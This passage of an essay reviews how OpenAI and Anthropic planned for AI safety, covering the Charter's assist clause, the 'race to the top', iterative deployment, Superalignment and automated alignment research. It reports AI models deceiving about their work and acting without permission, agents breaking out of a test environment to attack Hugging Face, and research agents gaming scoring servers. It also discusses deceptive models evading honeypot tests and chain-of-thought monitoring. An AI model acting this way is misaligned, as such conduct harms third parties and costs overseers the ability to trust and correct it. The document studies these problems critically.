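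It is also unclear what assisting would involve. OpenAI might lend computing power, second its researchers, or merely share safety results and stop training larger models. The first two would transfer much of what makes the company valuable, and competition authorities would probably examine any such deal between market leaders. Even a far smaller step failed in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated an agreement to test each other's models and got as far as contracts before it collapsed, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026).

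Whether the trigger was met depends on how one reads "before we do". One reading counts only the chance that the other project builds AGI first. If AGI were certain to arrive within two years, and OpenAI and Anthropic were the only contenders and equally likely to build it first, Anthropic's chance would be 50%, which is not better than even. If AGI had only an 80% chance of arriving in that time, Anthropic's chance would be 40%. On this reading, the clause can never apply to two equal competitors, although it was written for close races.

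On a looser reading, the rival needs only a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, regardless of who would build it first. OpenAI and Anthropic could then both meet the condition at the same time. If Anthropic had made the same promise, each would have to stop and assist the other, which would amount to a merger or a joint halt.

By late 2026 the looser condition had arguably been met, given METR's findings on task length and on the pace of research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, thinks OpenAI's internal results have led Pachocki to expect recursive self-improvement within a few years. The Charter's definition of AGI, however, covers most economically valuable work, and models were still weak at tasks that call for judgment.

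The strict condition was probably not met, since OpenAI has nobody to yield to if it believes it is ahead. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*, reported OpenAI's September announcement that its GPT-6 Astra model had overtaken Anthropic. In early 2018, by contrast, OpenAI's largest donor was telling it that it was hopelessly behind Google, so it would have given up much less by keeping the promise then. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, argues that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic has led to something like a race to build ever more powerful models, which is roughly what the clause was supposed to prevent.

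### Money and the mission statement

In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a company governed by the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns. According to a 2022 message that OpenAI later released, the board could also cancel all equity if safety required it. In its 2023 post on planning for AGI, OpenAI presented the cap and the Charter's promise to assist other projects as parts of one design. The cap would reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit, and the promise the temptation to race.

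OpenAI's 2025 restructuring removed the cap and gave investors ordinary shares. The Fletcher School afterwards valued the company at over $500 billion, and OpenAI valued its foundation's endowment at about $130 billion. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had won concessions to protect the charity's assets and predicted that "safety will be prioritized". The new structure also makes it easier to sell shares to the public. Shareholders who bought at that valuation would probably not welcome a decision to stop competing.

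OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its tax filings, six times in nine years according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Willison (2026) compares the versions year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. In its filing for 2024, OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety. The launch post has changed too. OpenAI's current copy has AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as possible" and omits the word "safely", which appears in Conn's copy.

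It would be easy to conclude that OpenAI stopped talking about safety, but the opposite happened. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website, dated from December 2015 to July 2025, and 30 research publications that used some form of the word "ethics". They counted 75 groups of related words by year, used software to cluster phrases with similar meanings, and read the passages about ethics themselves. These are some of their counts for the web articles:

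| Term | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety, safely | 13 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 2 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the articles (3.8%) mentioned ethics, compared with 17.2% of the 180 research publications that Wilfley and colleagues reviewed. They conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower language of safety and risk, leaving out questions of justice and who holds power, and they call this ethics-washing.

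The counts support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. They are raw totals, so they rise when OpenAI publishes more. Words also change meaning. "Policy" peaked at 143 uses in 2017 because in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, it means a system's rule for choosing actions. The team also worked from the 2025 version of the website, and their table gives no uses of "safe" or its variants for 2015, which matches the current launch post but not the original. The study does establish that talk of safety is a poor guide to what a company has promised, since OpenAI used the word most in the year for which it removed safety from its mission statement.

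### Whether the Charter still stands

OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, and the promise to assist a rival is still on its website. But in April 2026 Altman published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, pointed out that stepping aside for another project was not among them. As the nearest equivalent, Altman wrote that he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This covers more situations than the Charter's promise, including a joint pause, but it sets no condition for when it applies and doesn't require OpenAI to give up anything to a competitor.

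Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why the principles change, but he did not explain what had happened to the Charter's promise. In June, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five principles guide its work. It therefore seems that OpenAI has not repealed the Charter but does not use it to describe its plans.

The idea from 2015 has lasted better. Altman still prefers a future in which power is spread among many people to one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, he and Brockman wrote that competition helps prevent concentration of power. But they no longer rely on competition alone, and also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

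## 2021 to 2023: leading the field in order to make it safer

In late 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned along with six senior colleagues, and in early 2021 they founded Anthropic. Amodei had helped discover the scaling laws, which showed that AI systems improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. He told Billy Perrigo, for the 2024 TIME profile *Inside Anthropic*, that powerful AI was therefore "built from simple components" and that anyone with enough money could build it.

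OpenAI and Anthropic published plans within two weeks of each other in early 2023, and both accepted that a careful project could not expect to work without competitors. Under both plans, the developer would stay among the leaders, learn about safety from the systems it built, and influence how everyone else built theirs.

### Why Anthropic builds frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that nobody can work out by reasoning alone how advanced AI will go wrong, because there are too many possible systems and failures. It said researchers have to experiment, and that they need large models to do it. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods, such as having AIs debate each other, work only on capable models. Anthropic also expected that if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on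 them could prove it.

Anthropic therefore had a reason to build the kind of system it worried about. It acknowledged that its research might speed up dangerous technology, but it also thought that a cautious group that stayed far behind would be studying the wrong systems. Its compromise was to leave most of its capabilities research unpublished and to be "thoughtful" about showing what its models could do. Some people who had discussed its plans with Amodei believed it would only ever release second-best models. *Core views* contains no such promise, and by March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 was, by some measures, the most capable model available to the public.

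### Three scenarios

Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard alignment might be and said what it would do in each, without claiming to know which was true.

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques, such as training on human feedback, are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce near-term harms, and perhaps help policymakers with job losses and shifts in power |
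| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful AI, and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control, or give values to, a system broadly more capable than people | Collect evidence of this, sound the alarm, and help the world's institutions prevent anyone from building such systems |

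Anthropic also mentioned a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world might halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

Anthropic's plan deals with careless competitors only in the pessimistic scenarios, where institutions would stop everyone. In the intermediate scenario, where Anthropic expected to make the most difference, rivals would have to want to use its safe methods. The software researcher Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, complained that the company never explained why they would. He also found nothing about the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, all of whom would gain from going faster. Anthropic came closest to explaining why rivals would adopt its methods when it suggested that developers might invest more in alignment if it made their models more valuable. That is plausible for a method that makes a chatbot more helpful, but much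 less so for one that doubles the cost of training.

### What evidence would settle it

Anthropic recognized that its worst scenario might look like its best one until very powerful systems existed. If its training methods worked, it expected its models to appear aligned even on very hard tests, including "honeypot" tests that tempt a model to misbehave. But a deceptive model that recognized the tests would also pass them.

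A pass would then be weak evidence that the model is aligned. Suppose, for illustration, that an aligned model passes 99% of the time and a deceptive one 95%. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is aligned by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who initially gave the model a 50% chance of being aligned should raise that to 51%. Repeating the test adds little, because a model that recognized it once will probably recognize it again.

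Anthropic therefore made what it called a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse engineering a neural network into algorithms that people can understand. It thought this approach would make telling the two scenarios apart "merely very difficult" rather than nearly impossible. In May 2024 its researchers announced that they had found millions of "features", combinations of artificial neurons that represent individual concepts, inside a version of Claude. They could change the model's behavior by switching features on and off. This was progress, but to rule out deception, researchers would also need to know they had not missed the part of the network where it happens.

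Evidence for the pessimistic scenario is also hard to interpret. Anthropic said that the failure of its safety techniques would be a key indicator, but those techniques could also fail for several years if the problem were hard but solvable. It set no deadline. It said that it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had "sufficient evidence" otherwise, but it did not say what evidence would be sufficient.

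In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo that he would want "very strong evidence" before telling officials that there was a clear and present danger, and that such a claim would not yet be credible. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition for stopping depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so outsiders cannot check whether the company has met it.

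### OpenAI's plan to learn by releasing

In its February 2023 post "Planning for AGI and beyond", OpenAI put more weight on contact with the public. It planned to release steadily stronger systems so that the developer and society could learn from each before the next, an approach called iterative deployment. The developer can correct a system after seeing how people use and misuse it. Governments can write rules and workers can adjust while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI also abandoned part of its founding plan, writing that it had been wrong to think it should release everything.

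OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" aimed to "minimize" situations in which people have only one chance to get AI right. Altman's draft said "avoid" instead, according to *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (Soares, 2023). Nate Soares, who worked at MIRI, had told Altman that releasing weak systems would not prevent the one-shot problems he expected. If a chatbot lies to its users, they complain and the company retrains it. But the first system able to disable its overseers would be in a position no earlier system had been in, so its good record until then would be little evidence of what it would do next. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* was more sympathetic, and thought that if people will die because they can't learn by trial and error, it is not crazy to look for a way to make trial and error possible.

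Many of OpenAI's staff also thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. One reason was the risk of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. If AGI arrived only after another decade of chip-making, its owner could immediately run it on far more hardware, and its abilities might jump.

A commenter on the same post replied that developers could still buy many more chips if AGI came very soon, so the overhang would be large then too. OpenAI's spending also fits the argument badly. A follow-up comment on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* put OpenAI's 2025 deals for computing power at up to $1.5 trillion. OpenAI could answer that chips in constant use are not an overhang, but it could move those chips from serving customers to running a new system.

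### An early proposal to limit computing power

The same post contains an early version of pacing. OpenAI wrote that at some point it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to train new models. It also suggested independent review before developers trained future systems, and expected that AGI projects would need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". Three months later, OpenAI proposed an international agency.

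OpenAI did not specify a growth rate, a date, or who would recognize a critical juncture. Scott Alexander's essay *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the post to a hypothetical ExxonMobil statement, a fine one, promising to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. OpenAI's later statement *AI progress and recommendations* still treated slowing the whole field as a future decision, to be informed by safety research as recursive self-improvement came closer.

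OpenAI promised to "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the harms began to outweigh the benefits. Soares told Altman that this was too vague to understand. The promise can now be compared with at least one case. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within weeks, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still expected its future models to be more capable and said it would work on their safety, so the cancellation changed its release schedule but not its overall direction.

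### From a single moment to a series of systems

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) gives the clearest account of the theory behind iterative deployment. OpenAI had once thought of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers could only practise for the moment by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2, an early language model. By 2025 it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Developers would make each system safe by learning from the one before it, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

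OpenAI has edited its account of that earlier caution. It first called the caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. It later changed the word to "outsized", and it now says that it "initially" didn't release GPT-2. The new wording is less dismissive of the people who wanted more caution.

In the same statement, OpenAI rejected the kind of reasoning MIRI had used in 2017 and came close to declining to have an end-state plan. It said it would take incremental steps and keep measuring instead of "working backward from hypothetical end states".

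*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a useful test of the continuous view. OpenAI gave some of its staff a model trained to work on long tasks, and the model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

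In one respect it did, because OpenAI found the failures by using the model. But the lessons of earlier systems had not prepared OpenAI for this one, as critics of the continuous view would expect. OpenAI also learned all this without a public release, which shows that private use can teach a developer a good deal, though it doesn't help everyone else adapt.

### How the race to the top is supposed to work

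Anthropic's answer to Matuschak's question about rivals is the "race to the top", its name for leading the market in order to make rivals copy safer practices. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that when Anthropic becomes known for a responsible practice, some candidates accept jobs there because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This can work even on a rival that doesn't share Anthropic's worries, as long as it wants to stop losing people.

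Amodei named neither the practices nor the companies, so his account is hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but doubted that candidates' stated reasons for choosing Anthropic were a reliable signal. Candidates who want to fit in may cite whatever practice Anthropic is known for, and a rival may then overestimate how much recruits care about it. The pressure also weakens as other companies adopt a practice, because it no longer gives candidates a reason to choose Anthropic.

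Amodei admitted to "a real tension" in the plan. The leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also speeds up the field. He said that Anthropic had spent six years trying to manage this tension, imperfectly, and had many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to keep to its mission.

### A practice that spread and one that did not

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with roughly an employee's access inside an AI company. Their use is recent and has spread. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to using them whatever its rivals did. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published safety frameworks earlier, after Anthropic did.

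The timing fits Amodei's account, but OpenAI may well have given evaluators access for other reasons. The White House had backed similar steps for the whole industry, and OpenAI had just faced a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue.

Holding back a finished model to avoid starting a race did not catch on in the same way. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. About three months after Amodei made that decision, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In a partial exception, OpenAI later said it had postponed GPT-4 partly to reduce acceleration, as a LessWrong commenter pointed out. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking abilities, as *The Deferral Trap* recounts, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five months later. In both cases, though,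 the company was worried about what that particular model might do. Zeff still called such a cancellation rare.

Cost probably explains much of the difference. A company will copy a practice if refusing would hurt it more, through lost recruits, customers and goodwill, than adopting the practice would. A frontier developer can easily afford to admit a few evaluators, but giving up a product that might define the market would be expensive.

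How visible a developer's actions are also matters. In a 2023 report on signalling, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised developers to consider how to reveal a capability as well as whether to reveal it. Anthropic explained its 2022 decision in *Core views* three months after ChatGPT came out. The decision improved Anthropic's reputation among people worried about AI safety, but too late to affect what OpenAI did.

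### Whether each new leader adds a racer

Many critics accept that Anthropic does useful safety research but think its models make the competition more dangerous. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a "race to the top" on safety practices, and so pushes its rivals into both races. This is a bad trade if, as he believes, even the best practices are still far from adequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes the race to the top works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead, which weakens the case for being first.

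Both defenders and critics of the plan can cite the events of 2022. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV in February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had waited because it feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. He thought the wait had probably given the world "a few months" and lost Anthropic its chance to lead in consumer AI. To defenders, this shows how little one company achieves by holding back when others can build the same thing.

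But OpenAI was also concerned with safety. It had promised in its Charter to avoid a race late in AGI development, and it released ChatGPT in keeping with its plan to learn from deployment. Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they had helped build the competitor they later tried not to provoke. One LessWrong commenter thought ChatGPT had "massively" accelerated the race, bringing AGI closer and making coordination harder. As Perrigo observed, though, ChatGPT also alerted regulators to the risks, which was one of the benefits OpenAI had expected from gradual release.

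The developers' main reply is that the technology is coming anyway. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. This is a stronger argument against every democratic developer stopping than for founding another one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already at work in 2021, so the question was whether the benefit of a third company improving their behavior would outweigh the harm of it shortening the time available. Amodei believes that Anthropic has reduced the overall risk, but nobody can observe what would have happened if it had never been founded.

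He also denies that the lost time was worth much. He argued that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because models were too weak to show the problems that matter, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Soares thought at the time that researchers could do many years of useful alignment work during a pause, particularly on understanding how models work inside. Anthropic's own results support Soares on this point, because its researchers found those millions of features in a model from 2024 or earlier. Amodei may still be right that a year of research teaches more now than it did then. But interpretability work can take many years, and more of it would have been finished by the time the dangerous models arrived if the field had moved more slowly from 2023.

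## 2022 to 2026: having AI do the alignment research

In March 2022, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued that if people need many years to work out how to align AI, one way to finish in time is to have AI do most of the work. He thought a complete solution might be beyond human researchers, but they could aim instead for an AI system aligned well enough, and good enough at research, to help align more capable systems. He called this a minimal viable product, a startup term for the simplest version of something that is still useful. By August this was OpenAI's official approach, set out in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu.

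### How the plan was meant to work

1. Train language models on human feedback, so that they learn to give the answers people prefer.
2. Train models to help people judge work that is too long or too difficult to judge alone. One of OpenAI's models wrote critical comments on its own summaries, and people who had the comments found 50% more flaws.
3. Use these methods to build a system that does alignment research as well as people do. It would not have to be superhuman or good at much else, and OpenAI expected this to make it easier to align.
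4. Let the system take over more and more of the research, while people move from producing it to reviewing it.
5. Use the results to align a more capable successor, which then does the same for the system after it.

The plan depends on research being much easier to check than to produce. In 2023, Leike said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, that "evaluation is easier than generation" for many tasks, including alignment research. He answered doubters by arguing that if people can't recognize a good alignment proposal even with AI's help, they won't recognize one from another person either.

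But reviewers also have to be very reliable when they have many ideas to check. Leike wondered how good the best of a million AI-generated ideas might be. Suppose, for illustration, that one idea in a thousand is sound, and that reviewers accept 90% of the sound ideas and 1% of the unsound ones. Out of a million ideas, they would accept 900 sound ones and 9,990 unsound ones, so more than 90% of the accepted ideas would be unsound. For 90% of the accepted ideas to be sound, reviewers would have to accept only 0.01% of the unsound ones. Researchers can reduce errors that far by testing ideas repeatedly, but nobody can safely test whether a method keeps a superintelligence honest.

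OpenAI acknowledged that using AI to help with checking could amplify that AI's small biases, and that lessons from current models might not carry over if the technology changed abruptly. Its most serious warning was that the least capable models able to help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned". It was somewhat reassured that language models were not independent agents and did not need unrestricted internet access for this work. By 2026 its research systems were agents, and that July it discovered that some of them had compromised its research infrastructure.

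### Superalignment, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that would try to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. To test its methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether the methods detected them. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over the four years. Its definition of success included convincing the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved.

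OpenAI's Superalignment plan was easier to check than most end-state plans. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment of resources but did not see how the method made the hard parts of the problem easier.

The team's best-known experiment came out that December. People may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. No such system existed, so the researchers put a weak model in the human's place and had it supervise a stronger one. The weak model labelled examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained the strong model on those labels. The strong model might copy its teacher's mistakes, or it might work out what the teacher was getting at and do better. They measured this with the "performance gap recovered":

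PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak model's score, S is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels, and C is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If W is 60%, S is 72%, and C is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6.

GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks when its teacher was a model about as capable as GPT-2 and the training rule let it stick to answers it was confident about. It recovered much less of the gap between the teacher's performance and its own full ability when it had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. The result was encouraging, but the comparison with superintelligence is loose, because GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, and no such text exists for tasks that no person can do.

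OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited six people familiar with the team who said it had never received close to 20%. The team got a far smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more. Five of the sources said this got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

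The sources were anonymous, and several may have felt loyal to the team, but they agreed on the main point, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The promise was also open to interpretation. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later.

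Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and described an approach with more testing of models already in development and less theoretical work on future ones. The team that was supposed to meet the four-year deadline of July 2027 was disbanded more than two years ago.

### Bowman's checklist for Anthropic

In 2024 Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, published a checklist of what Anthropic or a similar company would have to do. He wrote that none of it was a firm commitment by Anthropic and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. He divided the future into three periods around "transformative AI", meaning AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research.

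| Period | The best AI systems | Main work for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Not yet transformative | Stay close to the frontier; align early transformative AI well enough to get useful research from it; build safeguards that hold even if it tries to do harm |
| "Making the AI systems do our homework" | Transformative, but not dramatically superhuman | Have AI researchers find ways to align far more capable systems; protect the models from the most capable governments |
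| Life after transformative AI | Broadly superhuman | No items; help to place the big decisions with legitimate institutions |

Bowman did not expect the first AIs that did research to be perfectly aligned. The company could tolerate some misalignment because it would not trust them with its most important decisions and would probably catch bad behavior early. But by the end of the second period, it would need to have "fully, perfectly solved" the core problems of alignment, or a problem almost as hard, such as making AI accept correction. He warned that this period might end abruptly if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

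The checklist therefore puts the hardest problem in the period whose length is hardest to predict. One reader replied that Bowman had not named any concrete research that might produce a perfect solution. The reader wanted a company to aim for AI systems that do research and can be trusted about as much as respected human experts, and then to delay far more capable systems for several years. Bowman's final period also depends on institutions that may not exist yet. He hoped they would have the wisdom and democratic legitimacy to decide well, but did not say how they would take over those decisions from the companies.

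### Anthropic's experiments

Leike also moved to Anthropic, and in April 2026 he was one of the researchers who had AI work on the weak-to-strong problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave each of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a vague starting direction, along with access to a shared forum and a server that scored their results. The agents otherwise chose their own ideas and experiments.

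Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat task and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They did much better when given different starting directions, because otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas.

The gains were smaller outside the original task. On new data, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding, and another method made coding performance worse. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, calls the method used in that last test the agents' most effective. Wen and colleagues call it one of the best and give it a score of 0.78,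 so that result is weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. They worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher. The researchers disqualified these entries and patched the environment, but the agents found new tricks.

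*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment on ten failures that developers worry about in real products, including deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to find a way of training a small model to behave better. The agents saw the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks, but the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. The researchers did not let the agents copy a stronger model's behavior, and they rejected any method that made the small model noticeably worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

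The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the smallest improvement for sycophancy and the largest for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a goal is measured. They also improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, the human proposals closed an average of 20% of the gap, and Claude's best methods closed 85%. Comparing the human average with Claude's best exaggerates the difference. Anthropic also reported that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues concluded that agents can supply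 many promising methods for people to refine.

They also tested something close to the 2022 plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's full process, which produced the finished Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

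This is the best evidence so far that one generation of AI can help align the next. But it covers only ten known failures, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing against the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The researchers did not check whether the improvement would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. The title of the paper's other version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is more cautious because it omits the word "reliably".

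### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki set targets for OpenAI to build a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. These targets covered AI research in general, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team had aimed to build an automated alignment researcher.

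In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) made the automated researcher the first of OpenAI's three main goals, ahead of accelerating the economy and giving everyone a personal AGI. They argued that people could not make enough progress on alignment without AI working alongside them. They also wanted an international organization that could coordinate action, including slowing frontier development when safety or society needed time to catch up.

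Their version of the 2028 goal was weaker than the one from October. They now believed that by then AI "may" be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research, together with its human researchers. They wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. OpenAI could meet this goal without building a fully autonomous researcher, so anyone judging in March 2028 whether it succeeded will have to decide which version to apply.

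In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met its intern goal, by its own measurements. OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In May, its agents were still running for less time than people worked, but in mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day.

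Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the 3.1 figure as days of research output, but it measures how long the agents ran, and agents can run for a long time without achieving anything. The figures on completed tasks are more informative. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Needing help fits the definition of an intern, but it also suggests that OpenAI was still some way from a researcher that can work alone, particularly as high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced.

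OpenAI could calculate success rates only for tasks where it could determine the right outcome, and much of alignment research doesn't have one. The company also admitted that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

### Pachocki's account of what is missing

In "An Alien Mind", published on the same day, Pachocki explained why. He divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, which includes understanding what people want and whose instructions take priority. Value alignment is whether it holds to broad principles, such as honesty, when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. An AI could be very good at the first and poor at the second. For example, an agent might take a harmful shortcut to its goal if no clear rule forbids it.

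Pachocki thinks the central difficulty is generalization, meaning how behavior learned in training carries over to new situations. More capable systems work on more abstract problems in less familiar settings, so more of what they do is unlike anything their developers tested. Developers mainly use two kinds of training to deal with this, and he thinks both have serious weaknesses.

One kind of training rewards the model for following written principles while it learns to complete tasks, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average, but it depends on training having covered the right situations. Pachocki cites an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did not apply the spirit of that rule to breaking into another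 company's computers.

The other kind builds on what the model has learned from human writing, for example by training it on text that encourages good behavior. The model may then think in generally decent ways, but hard tasks can weaken this tendency. If later training strongly rewards success, the model can learn to use decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

Because neither method is dependable, OpenAI needs to find out what its models have learned. It has done this mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI tries to reward models only for their results, not for this reasoning, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions when writing it. It also hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, because showing it would have created pressure to make it look presentable.

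Pachocki reports that this tool is becoming less reliable because models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down. About nine months earlier, Korbak, then at OpenAI, had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025) of similar threats, including reasoning that drifts away from readable English. Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with direct measurements of a model's internal activity. For now, he expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how far developers can trust their monitoring, which is one reason he hopes they will slow down.

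### Can an untrusted system establish trust?

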